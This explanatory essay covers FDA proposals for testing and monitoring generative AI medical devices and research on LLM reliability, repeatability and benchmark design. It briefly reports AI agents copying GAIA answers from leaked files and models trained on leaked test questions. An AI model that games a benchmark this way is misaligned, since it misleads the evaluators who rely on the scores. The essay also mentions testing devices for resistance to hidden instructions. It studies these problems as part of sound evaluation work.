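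A deterministic dosing rule gives the wrong dose if it receives the wrong data. Suppose a patient's last three fasting readings were all 118 mg/dL, within a target range of 80 to 130, but the app records one of them as 180. The average rises to 139, and the code correctly applies its rule and increases the dose. The default limit would cap an increase from 20 units at 24, but three such mistakes in a row could still take the dose to about 35 units unless the provider had set a lower maximum. Innolitics considers this the main risk in a product like UpDoc, because the language model is more likely to pass on the wrong facts than to invent a dose.

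The app can help prevent wrong readings by showing the number and asking the patient to confirm it, or by taking the reading directly from the meter. A range check would reject 1,180 but not 180. Omissions are harder to prevent. If a patient mentions feeling shaky since lunch and the model does not record it as a symptom, the app won't lock, and the patient sees no wrong entry to correct.

The approach is still viable despite this objection, but the model needs testing after all. The developer can run it on many recorded conversations and count how often the extracted facts are wrong, using the methods for measuring and bounding failure rates. This is much easier than testing a chatbot's medical advice, because a patient's reading has one correct value.

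### Requirements that no program can check

Many requirements are too vague to turn into code. A program can check that the drug and dose in a clinical note match the prescription, but not that the note includes everything important. Developers may then replace the requirement with something a program can measure. Bena and colleagues, for example, assessed the readability of explanations partly by Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which is based on the length of words and sentences, so a false explanation in short, simple sentences would score well.

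The practical approach is to use deterministic checks for the parts of an output that have clear rules and find other evidence for the rest. In a clinical note, code could guarantee that the drug, dose and allergies match existing records, while a doctor or another model judges the narrative. A model used as a judge can also make mistakes, so its miss rate needs measuring.

Code may be able to guarantee less of a product over time. Steptoe notes that UpDoc obtained clearance by keeping the language model away from the decisions, and expects later products to give models a little more of the decision each time. If a model could choose a patient's treatment plan as well as collect the readings, correct arithmetic would be much weaker evidence that the treatment was safe.

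### Human review as a safeguard

Where code cannot check an output, developers usually rely on a person. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians still double-check UpDoc because real use always brings surprises that studies don't. This is sensible, but human reviewers also miss errors, and they may miss a larger share as the model improves. People become less vigilant when a system is usually right, as the lead drafter of the EU's rules for medicine factories acknowledged.

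A more accurate model may not make patients safer if the reviewer comes to trust it and misses more of its errors. Suppose the reviewer always rejects 2% of correct outputs. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of its errors, then by the formula for checkers about 0.5% of approved outputs are wrong. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but the reviewer now trusts it and misses 60% of its errors, about 0.6% of approved outputs are wrong.

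Omissions are a particular problem for reviewers. A doctor who compared an AI summary with the patient's full record would find them, but the comparison would use up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

A hospital can measure its reviewers' miss rate by occasionally adding drafts with known errors to their queue and removing them before they reach a patient's record. It can also reserve human review for the cases that need it most, as UpDoc does when repeated dose decreases trigger a review. A doctor will probably examine three alerts a week more carefully than 300 routine approvals. But a rule selects these cases, so a patient whose readings the app recorded wrongly may never be among them.

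## The view that models should pass competence tests and be monitored in use

Supporters of competence testing want regulators to assess generative models in a similar way to doctors. Code cannot check most of what a medical chatbot writes, and human reviewers miss errors. Doctors' advice is also open-ended and varies from day to day, yet medical boards license doctors. No examination covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of the doctor's knowledge, senior colleagues supervise the early years of practice, and hospitals continue to review performance after that.

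The FDA explored this idea in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. According to the accompanying web page, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a policy change. Formal policy may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on medical AI in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue its key guidance until years later.

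The paper grew out of a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 20 and 21 November 2024. The second day covered monitoring after sale and how to manage changes to a device. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the meeting, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices.

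### Two axes of risk

The FDA outlines a grid for judging the risk of each device function. One axis measures how independently the function acts. At the low end, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. The next levels are directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

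Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of low and high risk. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk, as is advice on adjusting insulin, which the UpDoc app gives. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

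A manufacturer could not lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. The FDA would also look at how a conversation develops, because a chatbot that begins with general information may end up telling the patient what to do. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as harm. The law firm WSGR says a function that only reports a measurement can still be risky if the user cannot check it.

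*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is useful, but independence affects only part of that probability. The grid accounts for whether a supervisor can catch the model's errors, but not for how often the model makes them, which only testing can show.

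The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but considers the line between giving information and directing an action unclear. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design products around them. The term "direct impact" in the EU's draft Annex 22 is similarly unclear. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect in each part of the grid.

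### Ten things to test

Before selling a device, the manufacturer would have to benchmark the finished product, which means testing it outside patient care on well-defined, reusable sets of cases. Results for the foundation model, the general-purpose model the product is built on, would not be enough, because the product's instructions, reference documents, filters and interface all affect its answers.

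The FDA lists ten elements, from which the manufacturer would select according to the device's use and risk. The table follows Innolitics' account.

| Group | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How long the device takes to recommend urgent care as symptoms worsen |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to hidden instructions and emotional pressure, without refusing too much |
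| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, without settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses based on weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
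| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, no coercion |
| Generalizability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered input, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agents only | Acting safely | Noticing when a tool fails, asking a person before an irreversible step |

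The element on robustness, reliability and reproducibility deals most directly with varying outputs. Suppose a tester writes five versions of a message from a patient with chest pain and runs each version 20 times. The device recommends emergency care in all 20 runs of four versions, but in only 8 runs of the fifth, where the patient mentions "a bit of pressure". Its overall success rate is 88%, and all its failures come from one wording. A device that succeeded about 18 times out of 20 on every version would have nearly the same overall rate, but it would fail occasionally however the patient described the pain. To distinguish between the two, the tester has to try several wordings, run each one repeatedly, and report the results for each wording.

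Doing this for 200 patients would take 20,000 runs, so in practice another model would have to grade most of the answers. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025), a paper by FDA researchers, describes a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale in choosing between benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by a model. The FDA would allow a model to act as judge if it met the same expectations of independence as a human expert.

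It is less clear what result would count as a pass. Lenz argues that acceptance criteria should follow from the manufacturer's design requirements for a device, and that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. In the chest pain example, the manufacturer would have to decide before testing whether 88% is acceptable, and whether any single version may fall below, say, 95%. The ten elements specify what to measure but do not set these thresholds.

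### From stored records to real patients

Good benchmark results do not show how a device performs when busy doctors or worried patients use it. The FDA therefore suggests a second step, clinical confirmation, with five possible approaches. The table below lists them in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column indicates whether the evidence could be renewed easily after a change of model.

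| Approach | How it works | Repeating it with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored inputs from real patients | Cheap for single requests, harder for conversations |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its outputs are recorded and hidden from the people giving care | The new model can process the stored inputs |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the device | The actors have to return |
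| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge outputs for real cases, with or without knowing their source | The clinicians have to judge the new outputs |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial | The study needs new patients |

Conversations are harder to repeat because the patient's later messages respond to the old model's replies. If the new model asks a different question, the stored record contains no answer to it. A simulated patient can answer, but the test then depends partly on how realistic the simulation is. The FDA asks how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data.

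Some devices would not need a prospective study. The Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment, in which doctors do not see the device's outputs, would provide enough evidence. Shadow deployment is a good way to find wrong outputs without harming anyone, but it cannot show whether a doctor would have noticed them. A device meant to support doctors needs to be tested together with a doctor, and WSGR reports that the FDA recognises this.

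The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes. The FDA mentions a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, and the care patients would probably receive without the device, which could be none. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about how urgently patients need care 8% of the time, a typical clinician 5%, and patients deciding for themselves 20%. The chatbot fails against the clinician but is much better than no advice. Either comparison can be fair, depending on whether the chatbot replaces a clinic or serves people who cannot reach one. The manufacturer should therefore have to specify the comparison and the intended users together before the test.

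### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for more monitoring after sale. For example, suppose a device fails on 3 of 300 test cases. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends up to 2.9%. With 30 failures in 3,000 cases, the estimate is the same, but the interval extends only to 1.4%. Under the exchange, the FDA might allow the device to be sold after the smaller test and let the manufacturer collect the remaining evidence from real use.

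At the 2024 advisory meeting, Innolitics proposed a lighter burden before sale in exchange for monitoring in use. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Monitoring continues as the model and its users change. Innolitics is paid to help manufacturers obtain clearance, so it has an interest in a lighter burden before sale, but it is right that a single early study goes out of date.

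WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's paper:

- The manufacturer repeats the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.
- Independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs.
- Software looks for drift, such as a change in the patients, the data or the model's components.

A manufacturer would probably need repeated benchmarks, drift software and clinician review. Suppose a clinic begins offering an English-tested chatbot to Spanish-speaking patients. The benchmark results stay the same because the test questions have not changed. Drift software detects the new language within days but cannot show whether the advice has become worse. Clinicians can judge the advice, but they need time to review enough conversations. If the supplier replaces the model instead, the repeated benchmarks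 will probably show the change first.

Reviewing a random sample of outputs would be more informative than relying on adverse-event reports, because it finds failures that users overlook, provided the reviewers can recognise them. The FDA lists only one adverse-event report for devices like IDx-DR.

### How many outputs clinicians would need to review

Suppose a device had a failure rate of 1% when it went on sale, and the manufacturer wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Let $p_0$ be the old rate and $p_1$ the new one. The approximate number of randomly chosen outputs to review is

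$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.164+0.118}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 800.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Among 800 outputs, the clinicians should expect 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the manufacturer raises the alarm at 13 failures, it has an 81% chance of detecting the rise. The true risk of a false alarm is then about 6% rather than 5%, because the formula is an approximation and failures come in whole numbers. To keep the risk below 5%, the manufacturer would need to raise the alarm at 14 failures and use about 850 outputs.

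The calculation treats the old rate as known exactly. If the manufacturer has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, it needs about 1,800 outputs from before the change and 1,800 from after. Missed failures also raise the number: if the clinicians overlook 40% of failures, they would see a rise from 0.6% to 1.2% and need about 1,300 outputs to detect it.

At five minutes each, 800 reviews take about 67 hours of a clinician's time, which most manufacturers could afford. The delay is more worrying, because a team that reviews 20 outputs a week needs 40 weeks to finish. If the device produces 1,000 outputs a day, it will have produced about 2,800 extra failures by then. Reviewing 20 outputs a day would cut the wait to 40 days and the extra failures to about 400.

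A manufacturer that tests the results every month must also allow for the repeated testing. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, twelve monthly tests on separate samples have a 46% chance of producing at least one. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running total, suits continuous monitoring better. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, each failure adds $\ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693$ to the total and each success changes it by $\ln(0.98/0.99) = -0.0102$. The total never goes below zero, and the manufacturer investigates when it crosses a limit.

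One failure therefore adds as much as 68 successes take away. The total keeps falling back towards zero at the old rate, when there are about 99 successes for each failure, but climbs at the new rate, when there are only 49. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection, and the manufacturer can use simulation to choose a suitable limit before the device goes on sale.

### When the supplier changes the model

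US device law fits generative AI models badly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. But if a manufacturer rents its foundation model, the supplier may change the device's most important component. Koenecke and colleagues saw the effect of such a change in Whisper, whose rate of invented text fell sharply between two tests in the same year. An update can also make a model worse at a particular task.

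After an update, the old failure rates no longer apply to the product. The manufacturer can reuse other evidence to produce new results, including the test cases, the grading rules, and usability findings about unchanged screens. The FDA's paper suggests testing a modified device against the same capabilities as before. A predetermined change control plan could allow some updates without a new application.

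The manufacturer can apply such a plan only if it knows about the update. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would help with this. A manufacturer can negotiate notice of changes and the right to keep using a fixed version, at least until the supplier withdraws it. In 2024 Innolitics suggested rerunning a performance test every night, and asked the FDA whether this would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

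With a deterministic model, one different output would reveal the change. With a varying model, the manufacturer first has to measure how often two runs differ when nothing has changed. Suppose it runs 500 reference cases every night and classifies each answer as "urgent" or "not urgent". Two runs of the unchanged system normally disagree on 12% of cases, or 60 out of 500. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of this number is at most

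$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.12 \times 0.88} \approx 7.3.$$

One night, 80 answers differ from those of the night before. An unchanged system would produce at least 80 differences on roughly one night in 270, so something has probably changed. But with nightly tests, an alarm set at 80 differences would go off falsely about once a year. The manufacturer can rerun all the cases immediately and treat the alarm as real only if the new run also differs unusually often from the earlier results.

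Fang and colleagues found that comparing individual answers is more sensitive than comparing scores, in which opposite changes can cancel out. The manufacturer could also compare full texts or token probabilities, which might reveal smaller changes. A standard way to do this is a permutation test. The tester measures the difference between a batch of old outputs and a batch of new ones, shuffles the labels "old" and "new" thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled batches differ by at least as much as the original ones. If they rarely do, the model has probably changed.

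A detected change is only a reason to investigate, because the new answers may be better. Reference cases can also miss a change that affects only other requests. The manufacturer would therefore still have to repeat the benchmarks and monitor the clinicians' reviews.

### What a confidential master file would contain

The supplier knows its updates and training data but may not want to share the details with customers. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files". A supplier would send confidential information to the FDA, and a manufacturer with the supplier's permission could refer to the file in its own application without obtaining the details.

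According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for subgroups, its guardrails, commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device works.

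Such a file could partly solve a problem Drapeau raised about Annex 22, that a manufacturer cannot inspect a supplier's training data to check whether they include the test cases. FDA reviewers could at least compare the sources of the training data with those of the test. The commitment to give notice of updates would probably be more useful, because the manufacturer could prepare a new test before an update instead of finding out about the update afterwards.

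Suppliers may not take part, though. The FDA itself refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers could use good documentation to attract medical customers. That is plausible for a company that specialises in healthcare, but the medical device market may be too small to persuade the supplier of a general chatbot.

### Leaked test questions

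The FDA notes in its own paper that a model may have seen a benchmark's public test questions during training, which is called contamination. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 85% and 30% of its questions have leaked. A model that gets all of the leaked questions right and 80% of the others scores 86%, so it passes an exam it should have failed. The FDA also mentions saturation, where a benchmark has become too easy to separate good models from better ones, and questions that do not represent real patients.

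One remedy is to keep the questions secret, and the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold the test sets. But if a model runs on its supplier's servers, testing it sends the supplier every question, and regular monitoring would do so repeatedly. A contract can bar the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them. Testers can also add new cases regularly, ideally ones recorded after the model's training ended.

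Innolitics welcomes the idea of a common exam for all manufacturers because it would make their results comparable. A common exam would also give every manufacturer a reason to tune its product to the same questions. Secret questions that change each year would limit this tuning, as long as some stay the same so that examiners can compare results across years.

### How far a model resembles a doctor

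The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer manufacturers to show that a device reliably performs particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to state where the device is unreliable.

The objection has some force. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because people's abilities tend to go together, so a doctor who explains a drug interaction correctly in one question will probably recognise it in the next. A model may recognise the interaction and then miss it when the patient lists the same drugs in a different order. A model's mistake can also recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief affects only that doctor's patients. And a model's behaviour can change overnight when a supplier installs an update.

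In other ways a model is easier to examine. It can answer thousands of questions, be tested on the same patient 20 times without retaining anything from earlier visits, and retake the whole exam after every change. The FDA says that physician training inspired its approach only "at a high level", and the approach's ten elements divide competence into narrower abilities. The Chamber and the FDA are therefore closer in practice than the argument over the word suggests. The results become misleading if a manufacturer combines them into one score and advertises the device as having passed a medical exam.

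### Patients exposed before anyone sees the harm

Monitoring detects a failure only after the device has produced it. If a device fails in a test before sale, the manufacturer can repair it before any patient relies on it. In the earlier example, the device produced 2,800 extra failures before clinicians were likely to notice through weekly reviews, and rarer harms would take longer to find.

Supporters can reply that withholding a useful device also harms patients, especially those who would otherwise get no advice. Manufacturers could also reduce patients' exposure by running each new version in shadow deployment first, then giving it to a small share of patients, and expanding only if the reviews go well. This works best when failures are easy to see and the harm is limited. The case for the exchange is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that advises on rashes, but weak for one that decides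 whether a stroke patient gets clot-dissolving treatment, because a single wrong output could kill someone before any review.

The parties also disagree about who should be responsible. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also calls for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Manufacturer accountability seems right for benchmarks and model updates. But the hospital often holds the records that show whether a patient came to harm, so a manufacturer would need the hospital's help to monitor outcomes.

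### Unclear legal authority

The FDA left open whether it could adopt these approaches under existing law. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that the FDA may need new powers to adopt those for monitoring. Current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when they change its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. The Chamber adds that a device's position on the risk grid should not decide its legal class or route to market, because the law already governs both.

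The FDA has sometimes moved ahead of formal rules. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The FDA may be more cautious about relying on data collected after sale. Its earlier guidance allows this in some cases where questions about a device's effectiveness remain, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to do it.

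The FDA's authority matters more for this exchange than for an ordinary test, because the manufacturer gets permission to sell before it has done the monitoring. If the FDA could not enforce the monitoring, a company could stop reviewing outputs once sales began and keep its permission. The FDA would therefore need the power to demand the monitoring results, and to restrict or withdraw a device whose maker does not supply them, before it accepts less evidence at the start.

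## Does giving the same answer twice make a model more trustworthy?

Views differ on how much a repeated answer proves. Annex 22 calls for identical outputs in critical uses, while people who measure variation accept differing outputs as long as few are wrong.

Repeatability alone is no evidence that a model's answers are right. A developer could make a chatbot perfectly repeatable at any temperature by storing its first answer to each request and returning it whenever someone sends exactly the same request again, but those first answers would be no better than before. It is harder to say whether repeatability makes a model's faults easier to find and fix, or easier to overlook.

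### Repeatable, robust or correct

A model can be repeatable, robust or correct without being the other two. Suppose a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack in one of ten common wordings, and the right advice is to call an ambulance.

| Strength | How often the chatbot recommends an ambulance | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | In every run for one wording, never for the other nine | Depends on the wording, usually wrong |
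| Robustness | In about 30% of runs, whatever the wording | Varies between runs, usually wrong |
| Correctness | In 95% of runs for most wordings, 75% for "a bit of pressure" | Varies between runs, depends on the wording |

The patient would be safest with the chatbot in the last row, although it is neither the most repeatable nor the most robust.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take a stricter view of correctness and count a right answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. They also suggest a middle position on variation, in which repeated runs should not contradict one another when the system reports that it is certain.

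### A narrow majority

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 55% and the wrong answer, "no", 45%. If the software always picks the most likely answer and the computation is identical each time, the model passes all 100 out of 100 tests. If rephrasing the question then lowers the probability of "yes" by just ten percentage points, to 45%, the model fails all 100.

A tester who samples answers at random would see success rates of about 55% and 45%. Even a few runs would reveal the narrow margin. The chance that five runs all agree is

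$$0.55^5 + 0.45^5 \approx 7\%,$$

so five runs have a 93% chance of exposing the disagreement with either wording.

The deterministic version may still be the better product. If every request uses the first wording, as when software fills in a standard form, the deterministic version is always right, while the sampling version is right 55% of the time. If eight of ten common wordings favour "yes", the correct answer, by 55 to 45 and the other two favour "no" by the same margin, the deterministic version is right for 80% of wordings, while the sampling version is right 53% of the time on average.

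A tester using the deterministic setting misses the margin only if they try one wording and read only the output text. Running each of the ten wordings once would reveal the two failures. A tester who can see the token probabilities could read the 55% from a single run.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures several kinds of reliability separately from accuracy. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it doesn't include the newest ones.

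The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each task, with altered data formats, and with random tool failures at a probability of 20%. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was and used another model to search the records for broken rules. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics.

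| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same success or failure; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool failures, format changes and paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration; higher confidence on successes than on failures; Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the violations |

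Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task.

Most agents handled tool failures and new data formats well, but some did much worse when researchers reworded the tasks. On GAIA, models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy after the rewording, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

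Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes some loopholes in the GAIA test that the researchers closed. Agents could find the correct answers in a file or on websites that hosted copies of the test. An agent that copies the answer every time looks correct and repeatable, even if it can't do the task.

### A score that rewards consistent failure

The study's outcome consistency score is

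$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, and so does a task with five failures. Four successes and one failure score 0.36, while an even split would score 0. A model that always fails every task therefore gets a perfect score.

An error in the first version of the study's formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Princeton published a correction after four readers noticed it. Even the corrected score is slightly too high with few runs. A model with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because chance alone often produces uneven splits.

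Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and GPT-5.5 have similar outcome consistency scores on τ-bench but very different accuracy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a consistency of 0.76 and an accuracy of 20.5%, and its *GPT-5.5* page lists 0.83 and 79.5%.

Haiku also had a perfect score for robustness to paraphrases, which is the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Haiku was therefore no less accurate after the rewording, but it may have succeeded on different tasks. Its overall reliability score was 0.70, although it failed about four times in five.

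The results on GAIA need more careful reading. The least accurate model was right 12.9% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, equal to the highest of any model. GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time and scored only 0.60. But a model with an average accuracy of $a$ cannot score below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.55 for the weak model and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. On a scale from this minimum to 1, the weak model is 64% of the way up and GPT-5.5 57%. Most of the difference in their scores thus comes from accuracy. (Apart from a correction for the small number of runs, the rescaled score is the intraclass correlation.)

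The same arithmetic can make progress look like a decline. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to about 0. This is a good reason to always read the consistency score alongside accuracy, but it doesn't overturn the study's main finding, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a good reason to care about consistency anyway. It points out that developers can target failures that always fall on the same tasks. If an agent mishandles every refund above $500, for example, the company can send those refunds to its staff. This only works if somebody can recognise the failing requests in advance. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" fails just as consistently, but the company would have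 to discover every phrase that causes a failure.

### Does determinism conceal risks?

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, argues that deterministic inference makes evaluations misleading. Suppose a harmful reply to some prompt has a 1% probability. Always choosing the most likely reply would never reveal it, while a few hundred random samples probably would. The paper also warns that an attack prompt that works once on a deterministic model will work every time.

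The first part of the argument is convincing if the developer tests at temperature zero and then sells a product that samples at random. It is weaker if the product is deterministic too, because the 1% reply will then never reach a user who sends that prompt. The danger then comes from other prompts, for which the harmful reply is the most likely one. Testers need many different prompts to find those, whether or not the model is deterministic. A working attack succeeds more reliably against a deterministic model, but the developer can also reproduce and fix it more easily.

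The paper's first experiment used 17 models, now mostly old, and four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The researchers rewrote the questions in three ways that should not have changed the answers, and divided the average accuracy on the rewritten questions by the accuracy on the originals. They calculated this ratio for the single most likely output and for a majority vote of ten outputs sampled at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o's ratios were between 0.75 and 0.84 with the single output and between 0.87 and 0.93 with the vote. Most other models also did better with the vote.

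This comparison changes two things at once, since the second method uses voting as well as randomness. The vote would also be repeatable if a developer fixed the seeds of the ten samples. The experiment is therefore evidence for voting rather than for outputs that nobody can reproduce. The paper also reports gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on other tasks, but the better method in those tasks also selects from several samples.

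It isn't clear why voting helped so much. If a model answers with a single letter, a vote is only a noisy way of finding the likeliest letter, which the deterministic method finds directly. In the example with a 55% "yes", a vote of ten would pick the right answer only 50% of the time and tie another 23%. The gain may come from text the models wrote before the letter, since different samples can reach the same answer by different routes. The ratio can also rise just because accuracy on the original questions falls. The paper also has some careless errors. For example, one caption puts the ratios for LLaMA-3 8B between 0.89 and 0.96, then lists values of 0.80 and 0.86.

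The researchers object to making identical text the default goal, and prefer stable meaning and stable frequencies of the possible answers. This position is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which says that deterministic inference "kills". They call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, in which developers rerun old cases after a change.

### Replaying a run and treating like cases alike

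Regression tests and incident investigations require runs that can be replayed. Recording the seed and keeping the computation identical makes this possible, and the model can still give different users different answers.

Fairness is a stronger reason to want the same answer for everyone. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts. With a 60% chance of approval, two customers with identical claims would get different decisions 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). A customer who applied five times would have a 99% chance of at least one approval, so refunds would depend partly on persistence.

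A deterministic agent removes both problems when the requests are identical, but two customers with the same claim rarely write the same message. If the agent approves one wording and refuses another, it will refuse the second wording every time, and the same people may often lose out, such as those writing in a second language. To treat like cases alike, the agent must therefore reach the same decision however a claim is worded. Repeatability is enough only if claims reach the agent in a standard form that makes like cases identical.

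Equal treatment can also mean everyone gets the same wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A deterministic chatbot that made this false promise would have repeated it to everyone who sent the same question.

The Air Canada case is real, but it concerns a single wrong answer, not a decision that changed between runs. The refund example is invented. The Princeton benchmarks don't test court rulings or medical decisions, so they can't show how often variation would change the outcome for a defendant or a patient.

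### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers could build three versions of a product from the same frozen model. The first would always choose the most likely token, and the second would sample with a new seed each time. The third would take a vote of ten samples, using fixed seeds to separate the effect of voting from that of randomness. All three would decide the same 2,000 refund claims. Each claim would have a known correct decision, and several people would write it up independently.

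Two existing designs would help. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies repetition, wording and tool failures together, and judges an agent by the final state of the records rather than by the text the agent writes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares two settings by counting the tasks that are solved every time in one setting but not in the other.

Testers would get the same number of runs for each version on half of the claims, and would predict its failure rate on the other half. The researchers would then compare four results:

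- how far the predictions were from the actual failure rates
- how many decisions were wrong
- how often people with the same claim got different decisions
- how long engineers took to find and repair faults that the researchers had planted

If the predictions were worst for the deterministic version even after testers had tried several wordings, critics would be right that determinism conceals risks. If engineers repaired that version no faster, its supporters would lose their main practical argument. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several models, since the result may depend on how often a model's leading answers are nearly tied. Most likely, the deterministic version will be easier to repair but will treat people with the same claim alike only if its answers do not change with their wording.

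## Can testing rule out rare failures?

A single pass through the 2,000 refund claims would measure common faults well but would have an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects one claim in 10,000. Such faults matter once a product has many users. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites GPT-5.2-Thinking, which avoided violations in 99.9441% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks. The remaining 0.0559% would amount to more than 500 failures per million requests.

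Testing can rule out failure rates above one in a thousand with a moderate number of runs. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes a very large number, and the newer methods that need far fewer runs mostly produce estimates rather than guarantees.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of requests. A tester draws $n$ requests independently from real use, runs the system once on each and finds no failures. The chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

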